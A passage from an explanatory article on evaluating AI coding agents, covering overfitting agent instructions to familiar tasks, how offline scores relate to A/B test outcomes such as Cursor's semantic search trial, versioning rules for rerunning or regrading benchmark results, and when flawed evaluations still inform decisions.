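The new total isn't an estimate of how often customers' agents will succeed, either. If the company leaves out the installation task, the total rises from 20% to 80%, a larger gain of 60 points. The figures for the other three tasks, and the decisions based on them, stay the same.

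### Fitting the product to its own evaluation

Suppose the company repeats this for ten rounds, reading the failures, editing the instructions and rerunning the same tasks. The score will probably rise, but some of the edits will help only with these tasks. For example, an upgrade might fail because the test application keeps its settings in an unusual file. Adding a sentence about that file to the instructions would fix the task, but few customers have such a file, and all their agents would have to read the sentence.

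This is overfitting. The improvement on those tasks is real and repeatable, but it doesn't carry over to other work.

Unseen tasks can reveal overfitting if the people who edit the instructions never look at them. Suppose the score on the familiar tasks rises from 40% to 90% over the ten rounds, while the score on the unseen ones rises from 40% to 55%. Only 15 of the 50 points gained have carried over. Once the team reads the failures on the unseen tasks and edits the instructions to fix them, it needs new unseen tasks for the next measurement.

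Khan divides improving an agent into three stages. A team first repairs obvious faults, such as crashes, then adjusts the agent's prompts to suit particular models, and stops before it starts chasing the highest possible score. It is hard to tell when to stop from the familiar tasks alone, because the score there is still rising. A practical rule is to stop when new edits improve the score on the familiar tasks but no longer on unseen ones.

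Unseen tasks won't help if they have the same bias as the familiar ones. Anthropic warns that an evaluation that tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should may produce an agent that searches for almost everything. Similarly, if every task in an SDK company's evaluation calls for the SDK, the instruction "always use our SDK" will score well on familiar and unseen tasks alike. The company needs some tasks for which its SDK is the wrong choice. It also needs evidence from outside the evaluation, since the people who wrote the tasks may not have thought of everything customers do.

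### Offline scores and what users do

*Improving agent with semantic search*, by Heule, Jia and Jain, compares a search tool's effect on an evaluation score with its effect on users. The tool, which Cursor had given its agent, finds code by meaning, so a question such as "where do we handle authentication?" can lead to the right file even if the file never uses those words. In the offline evaluation, which involved no users, agents answered codebase questions with known answers. The tool raised accuracy by 12.5% on average, and by 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model.

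Cursor then ran an A/B test in which both groups of users had the same model and the ordinary text search, but only one group had the tool.

| Measure | Effect of semantic search |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in the offline evaluation | 12.5% higher |
| Agent's code that users kept | 0.3% more |
| Agent's code that users kept, codebases of 1,000 files or more | 2.6% more |

Without the tool, users also sent 2.2% more follow-up requests that expressed dissatisfaction.

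Heule and colleagues say the effect was smaller in the A/B test because that test covered all requests, many of which don't require a search. If a tool helps with one request in ten, its average effect is a tenth of its effect on those requests. The larger gain in large codebases, where finding the right file is harder, supports this explanation. But the offline test measured correct answers and the A/B test measured how much code survived, so these figures can't show how much of the gap comes from dilution. Both tests showed an improvement, which supports the decision to ship the tool, but the 12.5% would have been a very poor forecast of how much more code users would keep.

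Users may also care more about a loss than the team expected. Before Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, its evaluations showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at the lower setting. Users complained about the change. The evaluations had detected the loss correctly, but they couldn't measure how much users would mind it.

Field data have weaknesses too. Developers may keep bad code because they haven't read it, and people who complain aren't typical of all users. Jain says Cursor therefore looks for several measures that move together and doesn't optimize any one of them. A/B tests also take days or weeks and need many users. A company that sells an SDK usually can't see its customers' agents, but it can count support requests or calls to its service from outdated versions of the SDK. If those don't fall after the evaluation score has risen by 45 points,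 the company should ask whether the evaluation's tasks resemble what customers do.

### When to rerun, regrade or reuse old results

Every repair to an evaluation raises the question of whether its old results still count. The rule behind Terminal-Bench's version numbers, described earlier, sorts repairs like this:

| Number that changes | Typical changes | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
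| First | New tasks, corrected prompts, different tools, more memory or time | Rerun the agents |
| Second | A less strict test, a closed loophole, an adjusted LLM judge | Regrade the saved work |
| Third | Better documentation, a more dependable reference solution, a fixed version of a package that used to change | Reuse them |

In the four-task example, the company had to rerun the sign-out task because it had changed the prompt. If it had instead rewritten the test to click the sign-out button, it could have regraded the code from the first ten runs with almost no extra work, provided it had saved that code.

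The rule is a little too strict about removing a task, which doesn't by itself require new runs, since anyone with the results for each task can recalculate the average without it. The rule may also be too lenient about pinning a package's version, which leaves old results valid only if the package hadn't already changed in a way that affected them.

Private evaluations need version numbers too. Microsoft advises treating changed criteria as a new measuring instrument and recalibrating the judge before comparing scores. To keep a long record usable, a company can run both its old and new instructions on the new version of the evaluation. This gives it one fair comparison between the two sets of instructions, even if it can no longer use the earlier scores.

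### The case for using a flawed evaluation

Khan, who works on the coding agent Cline, thinks it is a mistake either to take evaluation scores at face value or to ignore them and go by how a model feels to use. Cline scored about 43% when its team first ran it on Terminal-Bench. It worked better with Anthropic's models than with several others, and studying the results helped the team improve Cline's support for those others.

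Khan describes 89 tasks, the same number as in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Buchanan and colleagues later found 28 defective tasks. The exercise could still have been useful, because a broken file-reading tool needs repair whichever task exposes it. But Cline also gave its agent more memory and time, which can raise the score without improving the product. Khan doesn't give a final score, so the account is better evidence for the method than for the size of its benefit.

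According to Anthropic, teams without an evaluation learn about problems from complaints, can't easily tell a real decline from noise, and need weeks to test a new model that other teams adopt in days. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, since early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough to see with a small sample.

A misleading score can be worse than none, because people trust it. This is true of evaluations like the search for an SDK's name, whose score stayed the same when 30 more applications worked. A flawed evaluation is useful only if its results change when the agent's work does, and whether its remaining flaws matter depends on the decision the results will inform. Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, accordingly treats checking that the results support the claims as part of evaluating.

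Imperfect evaluations are easiest to justify when a team is looking for faults to repair. The team can see each fault in the transcript, so an unrepresentative set of tasks mostly affects which faults it finds first. Imperfect evaluations are also good enough for rejecting clearly inferior agents and for shipping a large improvement that the company can easily reverse. In the four-task example, the company would have been right to ship the instructions even before repairing the sign-out task, although it would have underestimated the gain.

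It is much weaker for choosing between two agents with nearly equal scores or for advertising that one is better. It fails when the decision depends on the success rate itself. An agent that makes 1,000 changes a week without human review will make 10 faulty ones if its true success rate is 99% and 50 if it is 95%, and a grading error of four points is enough to hide that difference.
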